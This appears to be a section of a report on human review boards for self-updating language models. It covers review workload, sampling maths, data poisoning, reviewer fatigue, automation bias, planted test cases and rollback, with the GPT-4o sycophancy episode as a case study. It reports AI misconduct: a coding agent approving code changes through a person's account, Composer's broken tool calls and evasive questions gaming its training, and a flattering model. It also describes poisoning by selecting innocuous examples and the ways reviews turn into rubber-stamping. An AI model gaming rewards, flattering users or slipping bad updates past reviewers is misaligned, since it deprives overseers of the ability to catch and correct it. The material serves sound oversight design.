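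The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behavior and settle into whichever is nearest. Every copy in the test could settle into a harmless pattern, while an unusual series of users pushes a deployed copy into a harmful one. A single example is enough to prove that either problem exists, but good runs can't rule it out, however many there are. How common either problem is in real systems is still unknown.

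Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building systems that are easier to predict. An update rule can be contractive, meaning copies that start out slightly different become more alike as they learn. Developers can also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause learning when a monitor's predictions start to fail. Pre-approval already provides some of this protection.

A team can also run the same update ten times, with different seeds and the examples in a different order, and test all ten candidates. If they behave alike, the team can learn a good deal about the process from testing just one. If two of the ten no longer refuse requests they should refuse, the process is unreliable and the board has reason to reject it, even if the candidate under review is fine.

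### When testing can replace reading

Reviewers have to rely mainly on testing when an update contains little or nothing to read, as with direct weight edits and choices of training settings. Testing can also replace most of the reading for low-risk updates, such as those in the class for sampled review. For any update, a bad test result should outweigh a reading that found no problems, because the candidate's behavior is direct evidence of the update's effects.

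Reading the training data is still better than testing at finding faults that tests rarely trigger, like the one in the poisoned seafood recipes. If an update misbehaves on only one kind of request, and one in 10,000 user requests is of that kind, a test of 2,300 randomly chosen user requests has about a 79% chance of including none. A reader who notices something strange in the examples can tell the engineers which subject to test.

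People who read the training data also find material that a model should not learn even if its behavior never visibly changes. In the imaginary kelp update, one of the 400 training examples could be a request that still contained a customer's phone number. An adapter trained on it could get 95% of the 200 held-out queries right, and none of those queries would involve the number. A person reading the examples could spot the number and delete it before training began.

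## Work out how much review a given update rate demands

Finding one phone number among 400 training examples takes a person who reads all 400. At two minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work. In general, the hours of reading a system needs per day are

H = u × n × m ÷ 60

where u is the number of updates per day, n is the number of items somebody reads per update, and m is the number of minutes per item.

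In SEAL's test with 200 passages, the update contained 1,000 self-edits. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. The table shows the review workload at three update rates, assuming a person can read carefully for five hours a day.

| Update rate | Items to read | Hours of reading | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release a month, 1,000 items | 1,000 a month | 33 a month | One reader for about seven days |
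| One update a day, 1,000 items | 1,000 a day | 33 a day | 7 readers |
| One update per session, 10,000 sessions a day, five items each | 50,000 a day | 1,667 a day | 333 readers |

If two people have to read every item, the figures double.

Two minutes per self-edit is a guess, and probably too low. Zweiger and colleagues treated each self-edit in this test as a single document, but a self-edit can easily contain ten statements, which would give a reviewer 12 seconds to check each one against the passage. At ten minutes per self-edit, reviewing the same update takes 167 hours.

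Models can already generate training data faster than a person can review it. One round of SEAL's reward training tried 250 self-edits in about six hours, and a person would need more than eight hours just to read them. The system Atreja describes writes 100 question-and-answer pairs in minutes, because it can run up to 50 requests at once. A reviewer who spends five minutes checking each pair against its linked sources needs a full working day.

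### Reading a sample

The obvious economy is to read a random sample. If a share f of the items is bad, and a reader recognizes a bad item with probability r, the chance of catching at least one in n items is

1 − (1 − f r)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the sample size.

| Share of bad items | Reader recognizes every bad item | Reader recognizes half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
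| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reading the 299 items takes about ten hours. Once a dataset is large, its size hardly changes how many items the reader needs to check. But in a set of 1,000 items with ten bad ones, 258 are enough, because the reader never draws the same item twice.

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 299 items, that supports only the claim that fewer than about 1% of the items in the full dataset have a fault this reviewer would recognize. A dataset of 100,000 items could still contain almost 1,000 bad ones.

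### When a few bad items are enough

Whether 1,000 bad items in 100,000 is tolerable depends on how many it takes to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number matters much more than the share. They planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. When they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

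If the number of bad items stays fixed, finding them by sampling takes more work as the dataset grows. When 250 of 100,000 items are bad, a reader needs a sample of about 1,200 to be likely to find a bad one, which takes 40 hours. When 250 of a million are bad, the sample grows to about 12,000 and the reading to 400 hours, with no extra work for the attacker. However, the behaviors tested were simple ones with a trigger, and further training on clean text weakened one of them.

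Broad misbehavior doesn't take many examples either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were then misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect. A random 1% had only a small effect, but the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect when the researchers repeated those examples to keep the amount of training the same. The training data contained only bad advice, so these results don't show what share of a mixed dataset could be bad advice without causing harm.

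In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling the code examples, the rate was 22.3% for a mix with 20% insecure code, and models trained on a 5% mix still showed some misalignment. Reviewing a random sample of the training data would have worked better here than the usual test, because a reviewer who can spot insecure code has a 95% chance of finding an example within 59 items of the 5% mix.

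Sampling fails completely when no single item is bad. One of the methods Ye and colleagues used to build their collection selects examples from an ordinary training dataset without writing any new text. It scores each example by how much more likely a model would be to give that answer if told to show a certain behavior, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. A reviewer could have approved every one of them beforehand, because the effect comes from the selection. In the formula, r is then zero, and no sample is large enough. The method worked better for simple preferences than for more open-ended behaviors, but a self-training system also selects examples by score, so reviewers have as much reason to check the selection rule as the examples.

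### How often deployed systems update

Most language model providers release a new version every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The post describes no human review of the data or the checkpoints. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the company released the resulting model in September 2025.

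Composer's five-hour cycle allows almost five releases a day. In Jackson and colleagues' account, people appear mainly as engineers who fix the reward after monitoring detects a problem.

Hiring enough people to read a sample at this rate would be affordable. Reading 299 items from each Composer release would take about 48 hours a day, or ten readers, assuming a coding session takes only two minutes to judge. But those readers would probably have missed both of Composer's known problems, the broken tool calls and the evasive questions.

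Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If 200 customers each had their own version on the same five-hour cycle, there would be 960 updates a day, and the sample for each would take as much work to review as the sample for a model that everyone uses.

Updating within a session is technically possible too. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a framework that changes a model's weights during a conversation, though its publication is not evidence that companies use it with customers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method that gathers lessons from use and then trains them into the weights. Human review would fit naturally between the two stages.

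One commercial product offers human approval, but for updates to an agent's text memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and reorganizes its memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. Anthropic gives no figures on how many developers choose to review.

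### What a slow queue does to an approval

Review also delays updates, and training data becomes outdated while it waits. SEAL's reward depends on the weights the model had when it tried the self-edit. A self-edit that taught Model 14 something useful may do nothing for Model 15, which may already know it. Zweiger and colleagues warn that results from an older version "may become stale", so SEAL always has the current model write and score its self-edits.

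Cursor has the same difficulty. The equation behind Tab's training holds only for suggestions made by the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues add that, for Composer, older data increases the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Requiring approval before every update can keep the model from changing during review, but only if the system proposes one update at a time. If each review takes two days, a system that could update every five hours makes one update in the time it could have made nine or ten. If the system keeps writing proposals during those two days, they all start from the same checkpoint. Approving the first one replaces that checkpoint, so the remaining proposals contain data written for an outdated model.

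Queues also grow faster than people expect. In the simplest textbook model, with one review team, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = b ÷ (1 − b) × average review time

where b is the share of time the team is busy. A team that is busy half the time keeps a proposal waiting for the length of one review. At 80% the wait is four reviews long, and at 95% it is 19. If proposals arrive faster than the team can read them, the wait has no limit. A board that wants fresh approvals therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

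Part of an old review stays valid after the model is updated. A statement that matched its source last week still matches it, and a phone number is still private. But the reward, the test results and the predicted side effects depend on the starting checkpoint. Paulo and colleagues found that training on the same data made different models misaligned, but that the most influential examples differed from model to model. Successive checkpoints of one model are much more alike than those models, so approvals probably go out of date more slowly than this result suggests.

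When the starting checkpoint changes, the board can reuse the fact-checking results and have engineers repeat the training and tests. At SEAL's speed of 30 to 45 seconds per trial, rescoring all 1,000 self-edits would take roughly 8 to 13 hours of computer time and no human reading.

### Ways to cut the reading

Batching combines many small updates into one. This reduces review time for a board that samples, but not for a board that reads every item, since u falls and n rises by the same factor. Sampling 299 items from each of thirty daily updates of 1,000 items takes 299 hours a month, while a single sample of 299 from the combined 30,000 takes ten hours. But the single sample can only rule out a bad share of about 1% or more, which is 300 items, and all 300 could come from the same day, when they would have made up 30% of that day's update. If the new model misbehaves, the engineers also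 have a month of data to search.

Learning can suffer as well. SEAL's accuracy was about three points lower when the model trained on 200 passages together than when it trained on one at a time, probably because the passages interfered with each other.

Dreaming is also a form of batching, since it turns many sessions into a few lines of memory. That makes review quick, but the reviewer sees a conclusion without the conversations behind it, so a bad lesson like the customer-service agent's refund shortcut can look sensible.

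A board can instead review the policy that generates the data, meaning the model, its prompt, the filters and the reward, and let the individual outputs through. The policy may be short. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

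which is positive only when p is above 25%. A reviewer can work out from this one line when the model should stay silent, which would be hard to infer from millions of suggestions.

Reviewing the policy can also reveal faults that don't show in the data. Cursor's rule of discarding examples with invalid tool calls was visible in the training pipeline, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the model made such calls on purpose. Cursor's engineers overlooked this at first, so the problem is easier to see in hindsight. But when only the policy is reviewed, nobody sees the false statements, private details or planted instructions in the actual data. The approval also expires when the policy changes. In Composer's case, the model that generates the data changes with every release, so approval can carry over only for the rules around it.

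In exception review, software passes most items and people read the ones it flags. If it flags 3% of 1,000 self-edits, reading time falls from 33 hours to one. This works only if the software flags the items that matter, which aren't necessarily the most alarming ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad career advice that a safety classifier rated most harmful, the model's misalignment hardly changed. Removing the 20% with the most influence on the model lowered misalignment from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. A board that relies on flags should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged items.

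People can review exceptions after changes to memory are made. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from and lets developers restore an earlier version. Reviewing afterwards saves the most time, but the agent may already have acted on a bad memory before anyone looks.

The last option is to limit the size of each update, so that a mistake does less damage and the board can accept a lighter review. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers some support for this. Models trained on insecure code learned the task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoided much of the harm. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

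A limit on the number of weights an update can change is much less reassuring than a limit on the amount of training. Paulo and colleagues cite research in which an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause broad misalignment. In *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026), an AI agent directly edited the weights of Pinterest's image search model. A few edits raised the share of relevant results it retrieved by up to 15 percentage points, whereas an ordinary launch improves it by around 1%. A system also learns less from each small update, so it needs more of them, and their effects can add up.

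A stronger limit restricts which parts of the model an update can change. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Sharma, 2026) describes how YouTube's recommendation system trains new prediction tasks daily in small separate parts and blocks their training from changing the main model. This works well when each part predicts something different, such as whether a viewer will finish a video. But a language model produces all its behavior through the same stream of text, so an adapter can leave the original weights untouched and still change every answer while it is attached.

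These methods can be combined. It is safer to plan from the reviewers' available hours than from the update rate the developers want. Three reviewers who each read for five hours a day have 15 hours between them. For one daily update of 1,000 self-edits, they could read 299 chosen at random and 50 flagged ones in under 12 hours, and spend the remaining time on the prompt, the reward and the settings. A second daily update of the same size would need either more reviewers or a smaller sample. An update after every session would leave them time to review only the policy and a few exceptions.

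## Keep approval from becoming automatic

Even reviewers with enough time can stop checking carefully when nearly every update turns out to be harmless, because approving becomes a habit. No published study appears to have measured how many bad updates to a model's weights human reviewers keep catching over time. The closest thing is a plan in *VeriPhy* (2026), which proposes a system that revises its stored knowledge while its weights stay frozen. A late phase of the project would inject bad updates and count those that human reviewers catch but the automatic gate would have missed. The plan lists reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping as the risk.

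The rest of the evidence comes from analogous situations, in which people look for rare objects in images, doctors take advice from software, and programmers approve the work of coding agents.

### What a thousand updates teach a reviewer

Suppose 1,000 updates reach a reviewer and two of them are bad. The reviewer catches 70% of bad updates and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

bad updates flagged = 2 × 0.70 = 1.4

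good updates flagged = 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Of the roughly 51 flags, fewer than 3% are right. Each of the 50 false alarms delays a release and makes engineers run extra tests, and someone then tells the reviewer that the update was fine. A bad update that slips through may cause trouble months later, and nobody may trace it back to the approval. The reviewer therefore gets quick, repeated evidence that their doubts are wrong and hardly any evidence that they are useful.

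Scoring reviewers by accuracy makes this worse. The reviewer in the example makes the right decision on 95% of updates, while someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right on 99.8%.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

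*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People distinguished targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

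The same shift would change the reviewer's results in the example. In the standard model of such decisions, skill is

d′ = z(share of bad updates caught) − z(share of good updates flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. If the reviewer keeps that skill but becomes reluctant enough to flag only 1% of good updates, the catch rate falls from 70% to about 44%.

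| | Original reviewer | Reluctant reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good updates flagged | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad updates caught, out of 2 | 1.4 on average | 0.9 on average | 0 |
| Flags that are right | 2.7% | 8.1% | – |
| Decisions that are right | 95.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

A manager who sees only delays, false alarms and overall accuracy will think a reviewer who has become reluctant to raise alarms has improved. The change is worthwhile only if one bad release does less harm than about 76 false alarms. That may be true for an adapter that formats dates, but it is very unlikely for new weights that serve every customer.

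Inattention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and they attribute most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention.

Reading training data differs from searching an image, and the slower feedback might help reviewers. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rare, they stretched it to cover milder cases, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Feedback after every decision was linked to a larger shift towards answering "nothing there", probably because almost all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of updates wait longer for feedback, so they may drift less towards approval, or they may start objecting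 to trivial things. But the feedback they do get is mostly about false alarms, and bad updates at 0.2% would be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments.

### Deferring to the screening software

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed such over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. If a program flags 30 of 1,000 self-edits, a reviewer may be tempted to save effort by checking the other 970 less carefully.

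Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

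Knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. These scores average all six cases, so if the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about 23 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the course helped. The result still gives reason to doubt rules that mainly ask people to be aware of the bias. *Automation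 bias in the AI Act* criticizes the EU's law for paying too little attention to design and context as causes.

False alarms can produce the opposite failure, in which people ignore a tool altogether, as when doctors click past drug-safety alerts. But overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake, because the alert may be wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. A count of how often reviewers overrule their screening program is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks whether the reviewers were right.

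### Permission prompts

The closest large-scale parallel is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described the resulting approval fatigue. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

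In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent without telling them what the study measured, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

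Fatigue explains only part of these approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Still, the share of testers who didn't approve the command fell from 17% to 5%, as we would expect with approval fatigue.

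Users also turned off prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A review board can do the same thing in a way that looks more legitimate, by widening the class of items it approves automatically whenever the queue becomes annoying.

### Approving code written by agents

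Reviewing a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, resembles data review more closely, because programmers read text and have to judge what it will do. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People took part in reviewing about 16%, since other AI systems did most of the reviews. Some people may have read a change without leaving a record. But among the reviewed changes in projects that received both human-written and agent-written ones, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written changes and 8% of the agent-written ones.

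In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests that 400 people made over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, and the people whose approvals rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments. The typical size of the changes stayed the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

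The agents may have become better programmers, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule this out. They also did not count the defects that reviewers missed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) gives a rough idea of what review adds. It reports that 15.4% of merged agent changes first needed a reviewer's feedback or a person's own edits. The rest may have been good already or had faults that nobody noticed.

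An approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a startup where Manji was the technical lead. Over two weeks, all 263 changes to the main code had a valid approval from someone other than the author, as the rules required. For 71 of them, a coding agent had submitted the only approval through Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision and others rested on an agent's judgment, but no record shows which. At a release board, the agent that proposes updates should have no access to the reviewers' accounts, and the record should state both who made the decision and which account was used to enter it.

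### Could a weak review be worse than none?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected because a person will have the last word, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

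The argument also applies to self-updates. A company with an approval gate may let its model update more often, and on riskier data, than it would without one. In that case, the gate has increased the danger if the reviewers approve everything.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on human oversight as mixed. In some studies people have caught errors by automated systems, and researchers have learned something about what helps them do it. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk when the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over their own actions, and wants to do the job properly. Boredom can take away that control, because people can't act on good intentions when a task is dull enough to make anyone's mind wander.

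A release board can easily have the power to stop an update before it reaches users, but it is harder for the board to know when it should. In the study by Ye and colleagues, machine learning researchers did only slightly better than chance at predicting side effects from the data, and paying more attention would not fix that. A board that also sees results from a trial copy is better placed than the officials Green worries about, who often have to second-guess an algorithm one case at a time.

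Green's own remedy is compatible with this reply. Under it, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. A company that wants credit for human review of its model's updates could likewise start by measuring how many bad updates its reviewers catch.

### Planted test cases

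Bad updates are too rare, at two in 1,000, to measure a reviewer's catch rate from real cases. The board can instead have an independent evaluator plant proposals with known faults in the queue. The faults might include a claim that reverses its source, a customer's phone number, or a set of answers for which a model earned reward by cheating. Reviewers know that planted cases exist but not which they are. The training program must reject every planted dataset by its fingerprint, so that a mistaken approval can't lead to a real update.

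Planting bad cases also changes what reviewers learn from the work, because more of their flags turn out to be right. If the evaluator adds 20 bad cases to the 1,000 updates, the reviewer in the example flags about 15 of the 22 bad ones and the same 50 good ones. Nearly a quarter of the flags are then right, compared with fewer than 3% before.

Support for this comes from research on visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing searchers to slow down and having them work in pairs. Only one helped people detect rare targets. It alternated long stretches without feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. A board could do something similar by starting each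 reading session with a small batch that contains many planted faults and giving reviewers the answers immediately. Telling reviewers after every ordinary approval that the update was fine would probably do harm, given what Caruso and colleagues found about feedback.

Nobody has tested this on people reading training data. Planted cases also measure only the faults that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every phone number may still miss a dataset that makes a model flatter its users, so some cases should be ordinary-looking datasets whose side effects engineers have already measured. The board should score those separately and expect low scores.

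### Other remedies

Written predictions have some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. The prediction has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, or reviewers will start writing "no problems expected" automatically. Explanations sometimes made over-reliance worse, but they helped when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, which is a reason to show the evidence beside each of the screening program's scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also suggests giving people accurate expectations of how well a system performs. For reviewers, that means showing the program's record of misses.

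Fewer and larger decisions seem to get more thought. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want something different, so the gap is not only due to more careful review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the person who gets 500 will eventually approve a malicious action without checking it. That result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from observations of people. A board that combines updates to reduce the number of decisions also has to accept the drawbacks of batching.

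If either reader can flag an update, adding a second who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would cut the share of bad updates missed from 30% to 9%. It would also nearly double false alarms, from 50 to 97 per 1,000 updates. Readers may also relax when they know a colleague will check the same data. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, pairs of searchers who worked together did no better at finding rare targets, which is one reason to hide each reader's decision from the other until both have finished.

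Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, though they did not test it. Their data offers some support, since approvals rose as each person gained reviewing experience but hardly changed with the calendar date. However, when reviewers leave, their knowledge of which side effects followed earlier updates is lost. Short turns within the day might keep more of that knowledge, and the drop over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment suggests that they are worth trying.

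Refusing must be as easy as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written case, a meeting and an argument with the team that wants the update, reviewers will learn to approve. If a deadline passes without a decision, the update should not be applied, and nobody should penalise a reviewer for a refusal that proves unnecessary. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still had the stronger influence. A board might praise a well-argued objection even if later tests find no problem.

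### Signs of rubber-stamping

Three measurements can show whether review has become automatic, and each is easy to misread when it stands alone.

| Measurement | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per decision | A person approves 400 examples in 20 minutes, or three seconds each | An open window is not the same as reading |
| Refusal rate | It falls while the kind of update stays the same | The updates may have improved |
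| Catch rate on planted cases | It drops well below the reviewer's earlier level | The new cases may be harder |

Review time should be measured as time spent reading, not time until the decision. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer and shorter. The wait probably grew because the changes spent longer in a queue. Software that records which examples a reviewer opened, and for how long, gives a better estimate of reading time.

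A low refusal rate proves little, because a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 updates would refuse only two. A change in a person's own pattern is more telling. The reviewer in the example flags about 5% of updates, so the chance that the next 100 all pass without a flag is

(1 − 0.051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect such long runs of approvals. The updates may have improved, and that person can check by reading a few of them.

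The catch rate comes closest to measuring what the board wants to know, but it needs enough cases. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted faults will usually find between 10 and 18 out of 20, so a score of 12 is no cause for alarm. The same reviewer would score 8 or lower only about once in 200 tests. After a score that low, the board should give the reviewer a rest or a different task, and have someone else reread the updates that person has approved since the last good score.

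## Choose between approval before release and rollback after it

Even attentive reviewers miss some bad updates, so a board also has to decide how much to rely on rolling them back later. Requiring approval before release delays good updates along with bad ones. Under a rollback policy, every update goes live immediately, which avoids that delay but leaves bad updates in use until somebody detects the fault.

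Many arrangements fall between approval before release and rollback after it. In a staged release, the new model first serves a small share of users, then the rest if the results are good. In a timed trial, the old model returns on a set date unless somebody renews permission to use the new one. With automatic return, software restores the earlier checkpoint when a tracked measurement crosses a limit.

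A small trial limits the damage from a bad update but also produces less evidence of it. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day, and an update makes it give a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. A trial on 1% of the traffic produces ten dangerous answers a day. If one affected user in a hundred complains, the operator receives one complaint every ten days on average, and a three-day trial has about a 74% chance of producing none. After full release, the operator receives about ten complaints a day.

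Automatic rollback can act within minutes, but only on what it measures. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small models. In one case, it added 17 examples to correct two remaining errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system went back to the earlier version instead of adding more data to compensate. That was probably wise, because its corrections to a spam filter kept overshooting, first towards catching more spam and then towards fewer false alarms. Accuracy on labeled questions is easy to track, but many side effects have no comparable metric.

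### How a flattering GPT-4o passed review

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This was not a self-update, because people designed it, but like Composer's training it drew on users' reactions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

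The update went through a serious review. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk with each new model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery, which they did not explicitly flag. No release test measured flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

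OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good numbers. It chose the numbers, and afterwards described this as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
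| Monday, April 28 | The full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users are back on the old version, and paying users are due to follow that day, according to The Decoder (2025) |

Approval before release failed to stop the update, which was in use for about five days before OpenAI rolled it back. OpenAI took three days to recognize the problem and two more to remove the model, although the new system prompt helped sooner.

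The case gives less reason to rely on options between the two, such as limited trials and automatic rollback. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small share of users, and the results favored release. Software set to restore the old model when approval ratings fell would probably have left the new one in place. The fault was also unusually easy to see because anyone could notice it in an ordinary chat. A model that had become slightly worse at admitting uncertainty could have stayed in use much longer.

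OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening approval before release. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials go well. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

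A board can get some of the same benefit with little effort by letting testers require one more test. If a tester reports that a model feels off, engineers can read its longest and warmest answers, guess at the cause, and compare the candidate with the current model on a few hundred prompts. That might take a day, and in this case it would have had a fair chance of measuring the increase in flattery behind the testers' vague impression.

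### What an operator needs in order to go back

The operator needs to save every checkpoint it might want to restore. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. If it changes every five hours, a year of checkpoints takes up about 95 terabytes, which a company can easily afford. A trillion-weight model on the same schedule would need about 3.5 petabytes. At that size, the operator could keep only the recent checkpoints and those that people have fully reviewed. Adapters take up much less space.

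Rollback requires restoring the earlier model's system prompt, memory and tools along with its weights, because text that the faulty model stored can preserve the faulty behavior, as happened in Tallam's experiment.

Restoring an entire old checkpoint has an advantage over repairing a faulty one, because the old checkpoint has already been tested and approved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. A repair changes the weights, so engineers have to test the repaired model from the beginning.

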